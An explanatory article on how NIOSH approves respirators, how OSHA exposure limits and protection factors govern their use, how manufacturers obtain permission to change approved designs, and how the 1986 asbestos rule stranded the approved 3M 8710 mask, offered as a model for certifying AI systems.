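# Fixed approval of respirators and manufacturer liability as a model for certifying AI systems

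## Who approves respirators in the United States, and who decides where they may be used?

A respirator covers the nose and mouth, or the whole face, and protects its wearer from breathing in harmful dust, fumes, gases or germs. In the United States, the manufacturer submits each new respirator to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, which tests it and approves that one version. Under this system of fixed approval, the manufacturer may not alter the product under the same approval until NIOSH accepts the change. A separate agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), decides how much of a harmful substance a worker may breathe, and therefore where employers may use the approved respirator. If a worker who wore an approved respirator falls ill and sues the manufacturer, the case goes to the courts. This kind of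 product approval could also serve as a model for certifying artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

### What a filtering respirator does

Some respirators supply clean air from a tank or through a hose. Others filter the surrounding air, and the most familiar of these are disposable masks made entirely of filter material, such as the N95. The wearer breathes in through a mat of fine fibres. In *N95 Respirators and Surgical Masks*, a guide on NIOSH's blog, Brosseau and Berry Ann stress that the fibres catch particles that touch them, rather than working as a sieve. Large particles carry too much momentum to follow the air around a fibre, so they hit it and stick. Air molecules knock very small particles off course until they also touch a fibre. Particles of around 0.3 micrometres are the most likely to get through, so NIOSH tests filters at about that size.

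A thicker mat catches more particles but is harder to breathe through. Suppose one layer stops 80% of particles of a given size. A second identical layer stops 80% of what remains, for 96% in total, but doubles the resistance to airflow. By the same reasoning, going from 95% capture to 99.97% with the same material takes about 2.7 times the thickness and resistance. Manufacturers avoid some of this added resistance by using electrically charged fibres, which attract particles without making the mat denser.

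NIOSH regulates both sides of the trade-off between filtration and breathing resistance. Its approval rules, published online as *Approval of Respiratory Protective Devices* (eCFR, 1995), require unpowered particle filters to stop at least 95%, 99% or 99.97% of the test particles, depending on the class the manufacturer applies for. The "95" in N95 is this figure. The rules also set the same cap on resistance for all three levels. At a steady flow of 85 litres of air a minute, the pressure needed to inhale may not exceed 35 millimetres of water, and the pressure needed to exhale may not exceed 25.

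The cap on resistance serves safety as well as comfort, because people take off masks that they find hard to breathe through. *Impact of Low Filter Resistances on Subjective and Physiological Responses* (Roberge, Kim and colleagues, 2013) makes this point in its introduction, then reports an experiment by NIOSH and the manufacturer 3M. Ten people walked on a treadmill for an hour in each of three masks that looked identical but had resistances of roughly 3, 6 and 9 millimetres. Heart rate, breathing and reported comfort did not differ significantly between the masks. The sample was small and all three masks were far below the legal cap, so the result suggests only that manufacturers gain little by lowering resistance below 9 millimetres.

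As dust clogs a filter, the filter catches more dust but becomes harder to breathe through. The US Bureau of Mines, which ran the approval programme before NIOSH, therefore judged how long a dust filter would last by its resistance to airflow rather than its efficiency, according to Spelce, Rehak and colleagues in *History of U.S. Respirator Approval (Continued) Particulate Respirators*.

When a respirator's filter is good, protection depends mainly on fit, because air can leak in around the edge. Brosseau and Berry Ann note that nobody can predict how well a given model will seal on a given face. Somebody therefore has to check the seal on each worker, even after a laboratory has approved the design. A fit test does this by comparing the concentration of particles outside the mask with the concentration inside. A half mask, which covers only the nose and mouth, needs a ratio of at least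 100 to pass.

### NIOSH, OSHA and the employer

Federal approval of respirators came about fifty years before general federal requirements for their use. The Bureau of Mines started the first federal approval programme in 1919 and approved its first respirator, the Gibbs breathing apparatus, on 15 January 1920, according to CDC's *100 Years of Respiratory Protection History*. For most of the following half-century, federal guidance on when and how to use respirators was largely advisory. The weakness of that arrangement was plain by the early 1930s, when workers at the Hawks Nest Tunnel in West Virginia dug through silica, apparently without respirators from their employer. Congressional hearings put the deaths at 476, and Spelce and colleagues cite other estimates of 700 to more than 1,000, out of some 3,000 people who worked underground. The disaster hastened the Bureau's first approval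 standards for dust masks, in 1934, but did not lead to a general duty on employers to provide the masks.

Congress created both NIOSH and OSHA through the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. NIOSH took over testing and approving respirators. It also recommends exposure limits, but these have no legal force, and it does not regulate employers.

A NIOSH approval covers a complete respirator, never a component alone. It means that the respirator met the minimum requirements and that the manufacturer may put the approval label on units that match the approved plans. The certificate includes those plans and a quality control plan. NIOSH can revoke the approval for cause, for instance if the manufacturer fails to maintain quality control or advertises misleadingly. NIOSH and the federal mine safety agency jointly decide whether to approve respirators meant for mine emergencies.

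*Lessons Learned from 100 Years of Respiratory Protection* (National Academies, 2021) records a workshop at which Richard Metzler, a retired NIOSH scientist, distinguished approval from certification. A private certifier attests that a product meets some standard, and may never ask whether the standard suits the hazard. In Metzler's account, an approver first identifies the hazard, then determines what standard would protect against it, and only then tests the product. The distinction matters for any technology whose hazards are poorly understood, though in ordinary usage, including OSHA's, "NIOSH-certified" and "NIOSH-approved" mean the same thing.

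When a single agency approves respirators, a disruption there can halt approvals. CBS News' *Worker safety agency NIOSH lays off most remaining staff* reported that the federal government laid off most of NIOSH's staff in 2025, and that work stopped at the laboratory that vets respirators while around 100 applications were pending. The government revoked the layoff notices in mid-January 2026, so most of the staff, about 873 positions, could return, according to the University of California, San Francisco.

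OSHA writes the binding rules for workplaces. It sets a permissible exposure limit (PEL) for each of several hundred substances. The PEL is the legal maximum concentration in the air a worker is exposed to, usually averaged over eight hours. OSHA's general standard, *Respiratory protection*, requires employers to control contaminated air at the source first, by enclosing the process, ventilating the room or switching to a less toxic material. Where those measures are not feasible, or are not yet in place, the employer must provide NIOSH-certified respirators free of charge and follow the conditions of their certification.

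The employer is responsible for everything after approval. The employer estimates how much of the contaminant is in the air, picks a suitable type of respirator, arranges a medical evaluation, tests the fit on each worker who will wear a tight-fitting model, trains people and keeps the equipment clean. Workers' protection depends on these steps as well as on the device. Metzler told the National Academies workshop that in the first half of the twentieth century researchers found miners overexposed to some hazards while using Bureau-approved respirators, because the miners were using them improperly even though the devices met the standard.

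### The assigned protection factor

OSHA connects the device to the air with a number called the assigned protection factor. It is the degree of protection that OSHA expects a class of respirator to give in a real workplace, provided the employer runs a proper programme of fitting, training and maintenance. A factor of 10 means that the air inside the mask should hold no more than a tenth of the contaminant outside. OSHA's *Assigned Protection Factors for the Revised Respiratory Protection Standard* (2009), a guide for employers, gives the sum that follows from it:

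maximum use concentration = assigned protection factor × PEL

Take a dust with a PEL of 2 milligrams per cubic metre. A half mask has a factor of 10, so an employer may use it in air that holds up to 20 milligrams. A full facepiece on an ordinary unpowered filtering respirator has a factor of 50, which raises the ceiling to 100. (The ceiling is lower if the air would be immediately dangerous to life, or if the filter cartridge has a lower limit of its own.)

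If OSHA cuts the PEL to 0.2 milligrams, the half mask's ceiling drops from 20 milligrams to 2. In a workshop with 8 milligrams in the air, the employer could lawfully use the half mask before the cut but must afterward switch to a more protective respirator, such as the full facepiece, whose ceiling is now 10. The half mask itself has not changed, and its NIOSH approval remains valid.

OSHA assigns a protection factor to each class of respirator rather than to each model. A disposable N95 and a rubber half mask with 99.97% filters both get a factor of 10, because both can leak at the face. The Bureau of Mines used the same factor for half masks in 1965, based on fit tests on six men doing simulated work (OSHA, 2006). When OSHA made a full table of factors binding in 2006, it had reviewed a much larger body of workplace studies and arrived at the same number for half masks. OSHA also has separate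 standards for some especially harmful substances, including lead, with their own respirator requirements.

Respirator approval used to include a judgement about how much dust was safe to breathe. The Bureau's chief chemist for health, H.H. Schrenk, explained in 1939 that a dust respirator passed if the air coming through it held no more dust than was then considered safe, which for silica was 1 milligram per cubic metre. Since 1995 NIOSH has rated particle filters by the percentage of test particles they stop, regardless of the type of dust or its toxicity, and has left others to decide how much is safe to breathe.

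### When a worker sues the manufacturer

Product liability law lets people injured by a product claim money from the company that made or sold it. In the United States, it is mostly state law. It is important for respirators because workers' compensation schemes generally stop employees from suing their own employer over a work-related disease, which often leaves the mask's manufacturer as the obvious company to sue.

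The injured person usually has to show that something was wrong with the product. A manufacturing defect is a fault in how one item or batch of a sound design was made, such as a mask that left the factory with a torn valve. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every unit has it. Claimants often prove a design defect by pointing to a reasonable safer design, such as a facepiece that would have sealed better at little extra cost, though some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A third type of claim, failure to warn, concerns the label and instructions. The manufacturer of a mask that is well designed and well made for nuisance dust may still be liable for not telling buyers that it is inadequate against more dangerous substances.

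Lawyers can frame these claims as negligence or strict liability. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, for example in testing the mask or following up complaints. Under strict liability, a company that took every care can still lose if the product was defective. The two differ most for manufacturing defects and less for design and warnings, because many courts decide whether a design or label was defective by asking what would have been reasonable.

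NIOSH examines a respirator's design, label and instructions before approving it, so a manufacturer has reason to cite the approval when a claimant challenges any of them. The approval is less relevant to a claim that a particular mask was made with a hole in it.

### Three ways an approval can fall out of date

An approval records that a certain product passed a certain test, and people rely on it at a certain level of accepted risk. The product, the test, or the accepted risk can change while the other two stay the same. The difference matters because different people make each change, and because a change in the test or the accepted risk leaves the product unaltered.

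| Event | With a respirator | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Product change: someone alters the product | The manufacturer switches to a different filter material | The developer fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the existing model further on new data |
| Test change: the tester replaces the test | In 1995 NIOSH brought in stricter tests for particle filters | An evaluator drops a set of test questions that most models now pass and adopts a harder one |
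| Limit change: an authority moves the level of risk it accepts | OSHA lowers a PEL, as it did for asbestos in 1986 | A regulator lowers the test score at which a model must have extra safeguards |

A filter's efficiency figure means little unless one knows what the filter was tested against. S.J. Pearce of the Bureau of Mines made this point in 1958, in a remark that Spelce and colleagues quote: "Chicken wire is 100 per cent efficient against chickens, but not against sparrows." The new filter tests that NIOSH announced in the Federal Register (1995) changed what it meant to pass, but the masks already on shelves were no worse than before.

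After a limit change, the test result still means the same thing and the product still passes, but the authority no longer accepts a pass at that level as enough for some uses.

People who want AI models certified are drawn to prior approval because an outside body tests the product before the public depends on it, and because the approval applies to one identifiable version that buyers and courts can look up. The United States has about a century of experience approving respirators this way. Respirators are much easier to certify than AI models, however, because developers can retrain a model after release and the tests and thresholds for judging models are still changing.

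## What may a manufacturer change after a respirator is approved?

Under fixed approval, a manufacturer may still change any feature of the respirator, including the filter, the straps, the instructions and the factory's inspection routine, as long as NIOSH agrees first. Getting permission costs money, takes time and depends on NIOSH having enough staff to review the request.

### What the approval ties down

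The approval rules are Part 84 of Title 42 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 84.11 requires an application to include a full written description of the respirator, with drawings and specifications showing its construction and materials. Before applying, the manufacturer must also test the respirator at least as severely as NIOSH would, and it must submit the results (section 84.64). NIOSH will not approve the respirator until it has validated those results. NIOSH may test a prototype, but it can then require a second batch made on regular production tooling, and the manufacturer pays for both rounds of testing.

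If the respirator passes, NIOSH issues a certificate that describes it, states any limits on its use and refers to the drawings. Under section 84.31, the manufacturer must follow the design in those drawings in commercial production. NIOSH approves only complete respirators (section 84.30), so a company that makes filter material cannot get the material approved separately. Every mask manufacturer that wants to switch to the material has to apply.

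A manufacturer that uses the approval label must build the respirator to those drawings and maintain the agreed quality control (section 84.33). If it alters the mask without asking, the altered version cannot carry the label, and employers cannot use it where OSHA requires an approved respirator. The standard label includes this instruction for users: "Never substitute, modify, add, or omit parts."

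What a manufacturer may change after approval depends partly on how it writes its drawings. NIOSH's *Standard Application Procedure for the Approval of Air-Purifying Filtering Facepiece Respirators* (2022), its guide for manufacturers of disposable masks, lets them describe an accessory as "plastic" or "metal" if the material does not affect performance or design. If it does, they must name the material, such as butyl rubber, and may not add "or equivalent". They can also include alternatives from the start. The guide's sample drawing allows two materials for the outer layer and lets the factory either weld or staple the straps. A manufacturer with that drawing could switch from staples to welds without a new application.

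### Quality control as part of the approval

The approval also covers how the factory checks its output. The manufacturer lists the characteristics it will inspect and sorts possible defects into four classes. Section 84.41 sets the acceptable defect rate for each class.

| Class of defect | Likely effect | Acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Immediate danger to the wearer's life or health | None: the factory inspects every unit |
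| Major A | No protection at all, or reduced protection that the wearer cannot detect | 1.0% |
| Major B | Reduced protection that the wearer can detect | 2.5% |
| Minor | Little effect on use | 4.0% |

For major and minor defects, the factory usually inspects a sample from each production lot. In NIOSH's example, an inspector checks 50 masks from a lot of 200 for a Major A defect and accepts the lot if no more than one is defective. Simple probability implies that a lot with two defective masks (1%) passes about 94% of the time, and a lot with ten (5%) still passes about 24% of the time. A worker can therefore receive a faulty mask of an approved design even though the factory followed its sampling plan.

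Because the quality control plan is part of the certificate, following it is a condition of approval (section 84.42). A manufacturer that wants to change an inspection procedure needs permission even if the respirator stays the same. NIOSH may examine the factory's records and testing equipment and interview its employees (section 84.43). It audits approval holders' sites every two years.

These checks compare the product with its approved design. In April 2026, for example, PIP Global Safety told users in a notice on NIOSH's website that it had found "non-conforming product variations" in certain lots of two filter cartridges. Such variations are production faults, and there is a separate procedure for deliberate changes to the design.

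### How a change gets permission

Section 84.35 covers a change to "any feature" of an approved respirator. The manufacturer applies much as it would for a new approval, submitting revised drawings and a quality control plan. NIOSH decides whether the change needs testing and charges the manufacturer for the work. If the changed respirator meets the requirements, NIOSH issues a certificate of modification.

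A changed respirator only has to meet the same minimum requirements as any other. The manufacturer does not have to show that the new version is as good as the old one. For example, an N95 manufacturer could replace a filter that stops 99% of the test particles with one that stops 96%, and the mask would still meet the N95 filtration requirement.

In practice, the size of the change determines the type of application. For an ordinary change, the manufacturer applies to NIOSH for an extension of approval, and the respirator keeps its approval number. A substantially different design, or a different type or level of protection, needs a new approval and gets a new number.

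| Change to a disposable mask | What the manufacturer does | Approval number |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a typing error in a drawing | Makes the correction, keeps a record and sends it to NIOSH later | Same |
| Rewrites the user instructions | Applies for an extension | Same |
| Adds an alternative filter material with the same rating | Applies for an extension | Same |
| Adds a valve for breathing out | Applies for a new approval | New |

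Deciding whether a change requires a new approval number takes some judgement. NIOSH's parent department, HHS, explained in the rule that set the current fees (HHS, 2015) that a respirator keeps its old number if the change does not substantially alter its appearance or performance. Two manufacturers had complained that NIOSH assigned numbers inconsistently. They had a financial interest because some annual fees rise with the number of approvals a company holds.

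### A new filter material, from request to sale

In NIOSH's example of an extension of approval, a company that makes an N95 with one supplier's filter material wants the option of using another's. Both materials consist of two layers of electrically charged polypropylene. The current supplier provides the layers on separate rolls, and the factory assembles them into the mask. The new supplier bonds the layers along their sides and provides them on a single roll.

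The company first makes masks with the new material and tests how well they filter and how hard they are to breathe through. It then revises the material specification, the drawing and the table of parts, and updates its inspection procedures if the new material requires it. In its application, the company has to identify every approval the change affects, describe the change exactly and explain how it affects the product. It sends the application with its test results, sample masks and a $200 fee.

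A NIOSH reviewer checks the documents, decides which tests to run and sends the company a cost estimate. The evaluation starts when the company accepts the estimate. The filter test for an N95 exposes 20 masks to fine salt particles. NIOSH first loads three masks fully and notes when the most particles get through. It can then stop testing each of the other 17 once that mask reaches the same point.

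Suppose NIOSH orders this test, at $1,200, and tests of resistance to breathing in and breathing out, at $150 each. With the application fee and $50 to modify one certificate, the company pays $1,750. If NIOSH decides it does not need its own tests, the company pays $250.

Once NIOSH issues the certificate of modification, the company can sell masks made with either material under the original approval number. It must send NIOSH one of the changed masks as soon as commercial production begins (section 84.36).

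### Whether cost and delay amount to a ban

Modification fees are too low to stop many worthwhile changes. A manufacturer already pays NIOSH $3,000 a year for each registered factory, plus the cost of any audit visits. Modification fees add up when one change affects many products. For example, new instructions shared by 20 approvals cost $1,000 in fees. The manufacturer's own testing and paperwork probably cost more than the fees. When HHS raised the fees in 2015, for the first time since 1972, one commenter warned that manufacturers might cut back on research. HHS replied that the increases were too small to have that effect.

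Delay is a bigger obstacle. NIOSH's director, John Howard, reports in the agency's *eNews* (2026) that it took an average of 100 days to process an application in 2024 and 65 days between mid-May 2025 and January 2026. He credits simpler procedures, staff trained to do one another's jobs and earlier contact with applicants. The averages do not separate changes to approved respirators from new designs. Manufacturers cannot pay for faster processing because HHS rejected a paid express service, wanting to treat applicants equally whatever they could afford.

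A wait of two or three months matters little for a filter material that will stay in production for years, but it would be unworkable for a manufacturer that wanted to change its product every week.

The wait can also be much longer than average if NIOSH denies an application, because a resubmitted application goes to the back of the queue. NIOSH may deny an application because a drawing has the wrong revision number, or because the company took more than two weeks to answer a question. If one application in a series fails, they all fail. NIOSH may even deny a change because an unrelated part of the sample failed. A manufacturer with doubts about an older product therefore has some reason not to seek approval for a small improvement to it.

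The system effectively bans some designs because NIOSH has no standard to test them against. In 2023, NIOSH told manufacturers that it would not accept particle-filtering respirators with novel head fastenings such as ear loops, according to *NIOSH Returns to Conventional Processing of Respirator Approvals*, from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, a professional body for workplace health specialists. A company with an approved N95 could ask to change its straps, but it could not replace them with ear loops.

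The same problem affects respirators that combine an air tank with a filter in one unit, so that the wearer can use either. Soldiers, police and some industrial workers already use them. The approval rules do not allow NIOSH to approve a single unit that belongs to more than one class, so manufacturers have to wait for new regulations, however good their test results are. The government proposed a standard in 2024 and planned to finalise it in November 2026, according to AIHA's *Final Rules on Tests, Standards for NIOSH-Approved Respirators Scheduled for This Year* (2026). As of 4 December, NIOSH's list of published official notices did not include the rule.

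### When the regulator stops work

A permission system stops working when nobody is there to give permission, as happened after the layoffs of 2025. Johnson (2025), in *NIOSH Approval of Respirators Alive and Well (After a Close Call)*, reported that the approval programme did no work for six weeks from 1 April. In May the government reinstated 328 NIOSH employees, after lobbying by employers, unions and professional bodies. For a time, the returning staff could review applications but not run tests. By September the laboratory was again handling all kinds of respirators, though with less capacity than before.

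Existing approvals stayed valid during the halt, so manufacturers could keep making and selling their current designs, but anyone who needed a change had to wait. Waiting is inconvenient if the change would save money, but more serious if a supplier has stopped making an essential material or the change would correct a fault. Corrections go through the same process as other changes, and NIOSH asks on its application form whether a problem in the field or an audit prompted the request. Richard Metzler, a former director of the laboratory, told CNN that investigations of respirators already in use had also stopped, in remarks reprinted by the workplace safety magazine ISHN.

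The halt does not seem to have caused lasting delays. Dan Glucksman of the International Safety Equipment Association (ISEA), which represents manufacturers, told Johnson in September that products were reaching the market without delay, though the industry was worried about the next year's budget. NIOSH granted 528 new approvals in 2025 despite the lost weeks. The 65-day average covers only the recovery, since it starts in mid-May, after the complete stoppage had ended.

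NIOSH granted 142 approvals in the first half of 2026, and more than 9,000 are now active, according to its web page *About Respirator Approval Program* (2025, since updated). At that rate, it would grant about half as many in 2026 as in 2025. The laboratory may not have slowed down, because the count also depends on what manufacturers submit, and one product line can account for many approvals. Of the 142, 87 were for breathing apparatus with its own air supply and 43 were for particle-filtering respirators (NIOSH, 2026). Extensions do not receive new approval numbers, so the totals are also a poor measure of how many changes NIOSH allows or refuses.

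After the government reversed the NIOSH layoffs in January 2026, ISEA, the manufacturers' association, called the outlook "positive—but not guaranteed" in *NIOSH Staffing Cuts Reversed*. It expected the approval programme to face further scrutiny as the administration looked for spending cuts.

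## How did a lower asbestos limit take an approved respirator out of use?

The 3M 8710 was a disposable dust mask that the federal government approved in 1972. For fourteen years employers could give it to people who worked with asbestos. On 20 June 1986 OSHA cut the permissible exposure limit for asbestos to a tenth of its previous level and, in the same rule, stopped employers from using such masks where asbestos exceeded the limit. The 8710 became a stranded product, meaning one that is still approved but can no longer lawfully be used for a purpose its approval once covered.

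### An approval for dusts that scar the lungs

3M received its certificate for the 8710 from NIOSH and the Bureau of Mines on 24 May 1972, two months after the agencies issued new joint approval rules. NIOSH's list of certified equipment (1975) describes the 8710 as a single-use respirator for "pneumoconiosis- and fibrosis-producing dusts". Pneumoconiosis is a lung disease caused by breathing dust, and fibrosis is scarring. The approval rules listed aluminium, asbestos, coal, flour, iron ore and free silica as examples of such dusts. By the end of 1975, four other disposable masks, one of them also made by 3M, had approvals in almost the same words.

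According to the federal judge William Conley (2018), in *Kilty, Pamela et al v. Weyerhaeuser Company et al*, a lawsuit over the 3M 8710 mask, the mask's certification covered asbestos only at up to ten times the permissible exposure limit (PEL). The mask kept its NIOSH certification without a break until 1998, when 3M voluntarily stopped selling it in the United States. By then NIOSH had replaced the filter tests that the mask had passed.

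### From 12 fibres to 0.1

OSHA measures asbestos by counting fibres longer than 5 micrometres in each cubic centimetre of air. It reduced its original limit of 12 fibres to 5 in 1972, 2 in 1976, 0.2 in 1986 and the present 0.1 in 1994. The weights in the table come from the conversion OSHA used in 1986, and the ceiling is ten times the limit.

| Limit took effect | PEL (fibres per cubic centimetre) | Approximate weight (milligrams per cubic metre) | Ten times the PEL | Could employers use the 8710 up to that ceiling? |
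|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 12 | 0.36 | 120 | Not yet approved |
| 1972 | 5 | 0.15 | 50 | Yes |
| 1976 | 2 | 0.06 | 20 | Yes |
| 1986 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 2 | No |
| 1994 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 1 | No |

OSHA lowered the limit in 1986 because the evidence that asbestos causes cancer had grown much stronger since the early 1970s, and because most industries could now reach 0.2 fibres through ventilation and cleaner working methods. Noonan, Linn and Reed (1986) note in *A Guide to Respiratory Protection for the Asbestos Abatement Industry*, written at NIOSH for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that NIOSH, EPA and OSHA knew of no level of asbestos exposure without risk. The change had nothing to do with the quality of the 8710. In 1985, a worker could lawfully wear the mask in air with 20 fibres and, if it performed exactly as expected, breathe 2, which was ten times what OSHA would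 accept a year later.

Still, a lower limit does not by itself take a mask out of use. The ceiling had already fallen from 50 fibres to 20 in 1976, and the 8710 stayed in asbestos work. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling should have fallen to 2 fibres in 1986, which would have left the mask useful in lightly contaminated workplaces. OSHA found that spinning and carding asbestos textiles generally exposed workers to between 0.2 and 0.5 fibres, and that most employers could not yet reduce this without respirators. A mask that cut exposure tenfold would have brought 0.5 fibres down to 0.05, well under the new limit. But OSHA barred the 8710 from that work too, for reasons beyond the ceiling.

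### The 0.05-milligram cut-off

At the time, NIOSH approved ordinary dust filters only for dusts with an exposure limit of at least 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Dusts with lower limits, which are generally more toxic, required high-efficiency filters, often called HEPA filters, the most effective class. The scope of an approval could therefore depend on a limit set by another agency, OSHA. If OSHA lowered a dust's limit below 0.05 milligrams, every ordinary dust filter became unsuitable for that dust at once.

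OSHA gave this as its first reason for requiring high-efficiency filters against asbestos. To make the argument it had to turn a count of fibres into a weight, and it took a conversion factor from an advisory panel's report. By that factor, the new limit of 0.2 fibres came to 0.006 milligrams. The old limit can be converted in the same way:

0.006 ÷ 0.2 = 0.03 milligrams per cubic metre for each fibre per cubic centimetre

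old limit: 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 milligrams

new limit: 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 milligrams

The old limit was just above the cut-off of 0.05, and the new one was about an eighth of the cut-off. By OSHA's reasoning, lowering the limit was enough to rule out ordinary filters for asbestos, even though neither the filters nor the cut-off had changed.

OSHA cut the asbestos limit by nine-tenths, but a cut of a fifth would have had the same effect on ordinary filters. The cut-off corresponds to about 1.7 fibres, so a new limit of 1.6 would also have fallen below it.

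The conversion is rough because asbestos fibres vary in length and thickness, so a given number of them has no fixed weight. This uncertainty matters for the old limit, but less for the new one. If the true factor were 0.024 rather than 0.03, 2 fibres would weigh 0.048 milligrams, and asbestos would have been below the cut-off since 1976. At the new limit, 0.2 fibres would weigh more than 0.05 milligrams only if the true factor were more than eight times 0.03.

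### Did the approval lapse, or did OSHA forbid the use?

OSHA wrote that NIOSH's certification of ordinary filters was "not valid" for substances with limits below the cut-off. If that applied to the 8710, its approval for asbestos expired under its own terms when the limit fell, and OSHA was only reporting that.

The approval rules do not support this reading for the 8710. Section 11.130 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reprinted in NIOSH's 1975 list, set out the categories of dust respirator. OSHA cited paragraphs (a) and (c), which contained the cut-off but covered respirators with replaceable or reusable filters. Single-use masks such as the 8710 came under paragraph (h), which named asbestos and had no cut-off. Paragraph (f), which covered masks with replaceable filters for use against asbestos, had no cut-off either.

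NIOSH's list supports the same conclusion. NIOSH approved several masks for the general category of dusts with limits of at least 0.05 milligrams "and asbestos-containing dusts and mists", but approved others for the general category alone. It would not have needed to mention asbestos separately if it had thought that the general category settled whether a mask was suitable for asbestos.

The general cut-off also fits asbestos badly. For dusts that hygienists counted rather than weighed, the rules had an alternative cut-off of 2 million particles per cubic foot, or about 71 per cubic centimetre. Every asbestos limit in the table is far below that, even the original 12 fibres per cubic centimetre. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since the asbestos count leaves out short fibres and other particles. But a literal comparison would have ruled out ordinary filters for asbestos from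 the start, and NIOSH was approving them for that use at the time.

NIOSH also kept a version of the old category when it moved its approval rules to Part 84 of Title 42 in 1995. *Respirators; description*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still lists asbestos among the dusts in that category without a cut-off. In the September 1986 revision of their guide, Noonan and colleagues told employers that OSHA had "disallowed" single-use masks and filters below high efficiency where exposure exceeded the PEL, but they did not mention any lapse of approval.

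A better argument is that the approval never fully covered asbestos. Jon May of NIOSH made it in a letter to all respirator manufacturers, which OSHA quoted. The 8710 was approved for dusts that scar the lungs. Asbestos does that, but it also causes cancer, and May wrote that the scarring "pales in significance" next to the cancer. He added that NIOSH did not take the position that single-use masks gave adequate protection against the cancer. On this view, the approval covered asbestos as a cause of scarring but not as a cause of cancer. The distinction was of little use to workers, because the same fibres posed both risks.

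NIOSH's advice was much stricter than OSHA's rule. For removal and maintenance work with any detectable asbestos in the air, NIOSH and EPA recommended respirators that supply clean air under pressure. OSHA required them only when asbestos levels exceeded 1,000 times the PEL, or 200 fibres per cubic centimetre. NIOSH was therefore advising these workers against all filter masks, including the high-efficiency ones that it approved and OSHA still allowed.

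Most likely, OSHA banned the 3M 8710 from asbestos work and its NIOSH approval remained in force. Employers who had stocked the mask had to buy another respirator for that work whether or not the approval survived. But if it did, 3M could go on selling the mask as NIOSH-approved for other dusts, and OSHA could in principle have allowed it for asbestos work again by amending its own rule, without a new application to NIOSH.

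### The evidence on how well the masks worked

OSHA based its decision on both the cut-off and some evidence that ordinary filters performed poorly against asbestos, which would have been a concern under the old limit too. NIOSH tested these filters with fine silica dust, and May doubted that the replaceable and reusable ones would keep removing asbestos for as long as people were supposed to use them.

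A study by the Los Alamos laboratory added to this doubt. The researchers exposed five filters that the government had approved for asbestos to airborne chrysotile, the most common type. They tested filters fresh from the package, after exposure to an oil mist, and after long storage in humid air. According to OSHA, only the one high-efficiency filter worked consistently well in all these conditions, while results for the other four varied. Oil and moisture may have weakened the electric charge on which some filters depend. The study tested only five filters and did not measure leaks around the face, but it did use asbestos itself, under conditions common in factories.

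The chemical company DuPont sent OSHA a study with contrary results. It measured workplace protection factors, meaning the protection people got while doing their jobs. Five of the six respirators tested gave factors of 10 or more, and the sixth gave 5 or more. Several commenters agreed with DuPont that half masks without high-efficiency filters reliably protected workers at up to ten times the PEL.

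OSHA objected that DuPont had finished the study too late for anyone to question it at the public hearing, had tested products from only a few manufacturers, and had not reported how large the errors in its fibre counts might be. Some results also looked odd. A disposable mask, the 3M 9910, protected workers almost as well as a breathing apparatus with its own air tank, and far better than a rubber half mask with high-efficiency filters.

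Counting errors could produce a result like that. When a mask works well, very few fibres get inside, so the protection factor is calculated by dividing by a number close to zero. If the analyst finds one fibre instead of three, the factor triples. But OSHA was partly judging the data by the accepted ranking of respirators, and new data might have corrected that ranking.

OSHA also calculated with 99% confidence that up to 16% of users of ordinary dust, fume and mist filters might get a factor below 10 under similar conditions. Yet all the workers had passed a fit test, which should have screened out anyone with a factor that low. The 16% is an upper limit, not an estimate of how many people the masks failed, and it could be due to a small study as much as to a bad mask. For example, if researchers tested 26 people and all of them had a factor of at least 10, the 99% upper limit on failures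 would still be about 16%.

OSHA's most practical objection was that DuPont ran a better respirator programme than most employers. A mask that reaches a protection factor of 10 under close supervision may not do so in a workplace where nobody checks the straps. But the same objection applies to every tight-fitting mask, including the high-efficiency half masks that OSHA continued to allow.

### Why the 8710 did not get an exception

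OSHA wrote that the 8710 mask "appears to provide better protection than the other respirators in its class", but declined to treat it differently from the others.

OSHA made no exceptions, partly because it considered the data too limited and inconsistent to justify them. The studies might show that one mask was better than another, but OSHA did not think they showed that any mask was reliable. OSHA also wanted to protect the classification system, which had been in place for years and had given some assurance of quality. It called for more field tests but kept to the principle that employers should select respirators by the performance of the whole class.

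Such a rule is practical because an employer or inspector can easily tell whether a mask is disposable, and OSHA does not have to review separate evidence for every model on the market. But it disadvantages the manufacturer of an unusually good product. NIOSH had approved the 8710 as an individual design, but OSHA excluded disposable masks as a group.

OSHA did not accuse 3M of departing from the approved design. People who sued the company later alleged that many 8710s were harder to breathe through than the approval allowed, but OSHA's stated reasons did not include this.

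### What 3M could do about it

3M could keep selling the 8710 for other dusts, and its approval continued for another twelve years. But to supply workplaces where asbestos exceeded the limit, 3M needed a different kind of product, such as a half mask with high-efficiency filters, which would have to pass NIOSH's stricter requirements for that class. Even a much better ordinary filter would have left the 8710 in the excluded class.

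3M could also pay for further field testing, which OSHA had invited, and petition OSHA to amend the rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Act also gives anyone whom a new standard may harm 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Applying to NIOSH would not have helped, because NIOSH had not withdrawn the approval and could not change OSHA's rule.

Manufacturers could narrow their own advice before OSHA acted. May had addressed his letter to all respirator manufacturers, and OSHA had it on file before the final rule came out. Another manufacturer, Norton, told OSHA that it recommended high-efficiency filters in a rubber half mask or full facepiece for the best protection an unpowered filter mask could give. It recommended them for air with less than 20 fibres, which was the ceiling for half masks under the old limit. These filters were better than the minimum the government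 still accepted.

3M could not undo past asbestos exposure in 1986. The new limit applied to future work, and earlier use of the mask within its ceiling had been lawful. But according to an OSHA passage that Noonan and colleagues quote, lung cancer from asbestos usually takes more than 20 years to appear, so illnesses from exposure in the 1970s could emerge long after the mask went out of use. In the case before Conley, two workers at a Wisconsin door factory learned in 2015 that they had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. The factory had stopped using asbestos in its doors in 1978, eight years before OSHA excluded the 8710.

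### OSHA's proposal of 2025

OSHA's *Asbestos* (2025) proposes to undo part of the 1986 rule by removing the requirement for high-efficiency filters from the asbestos standards for general industry, shipyards and construction. Employers would instead choose respirators mainly by assigned protection factor, as they do for many other substances.

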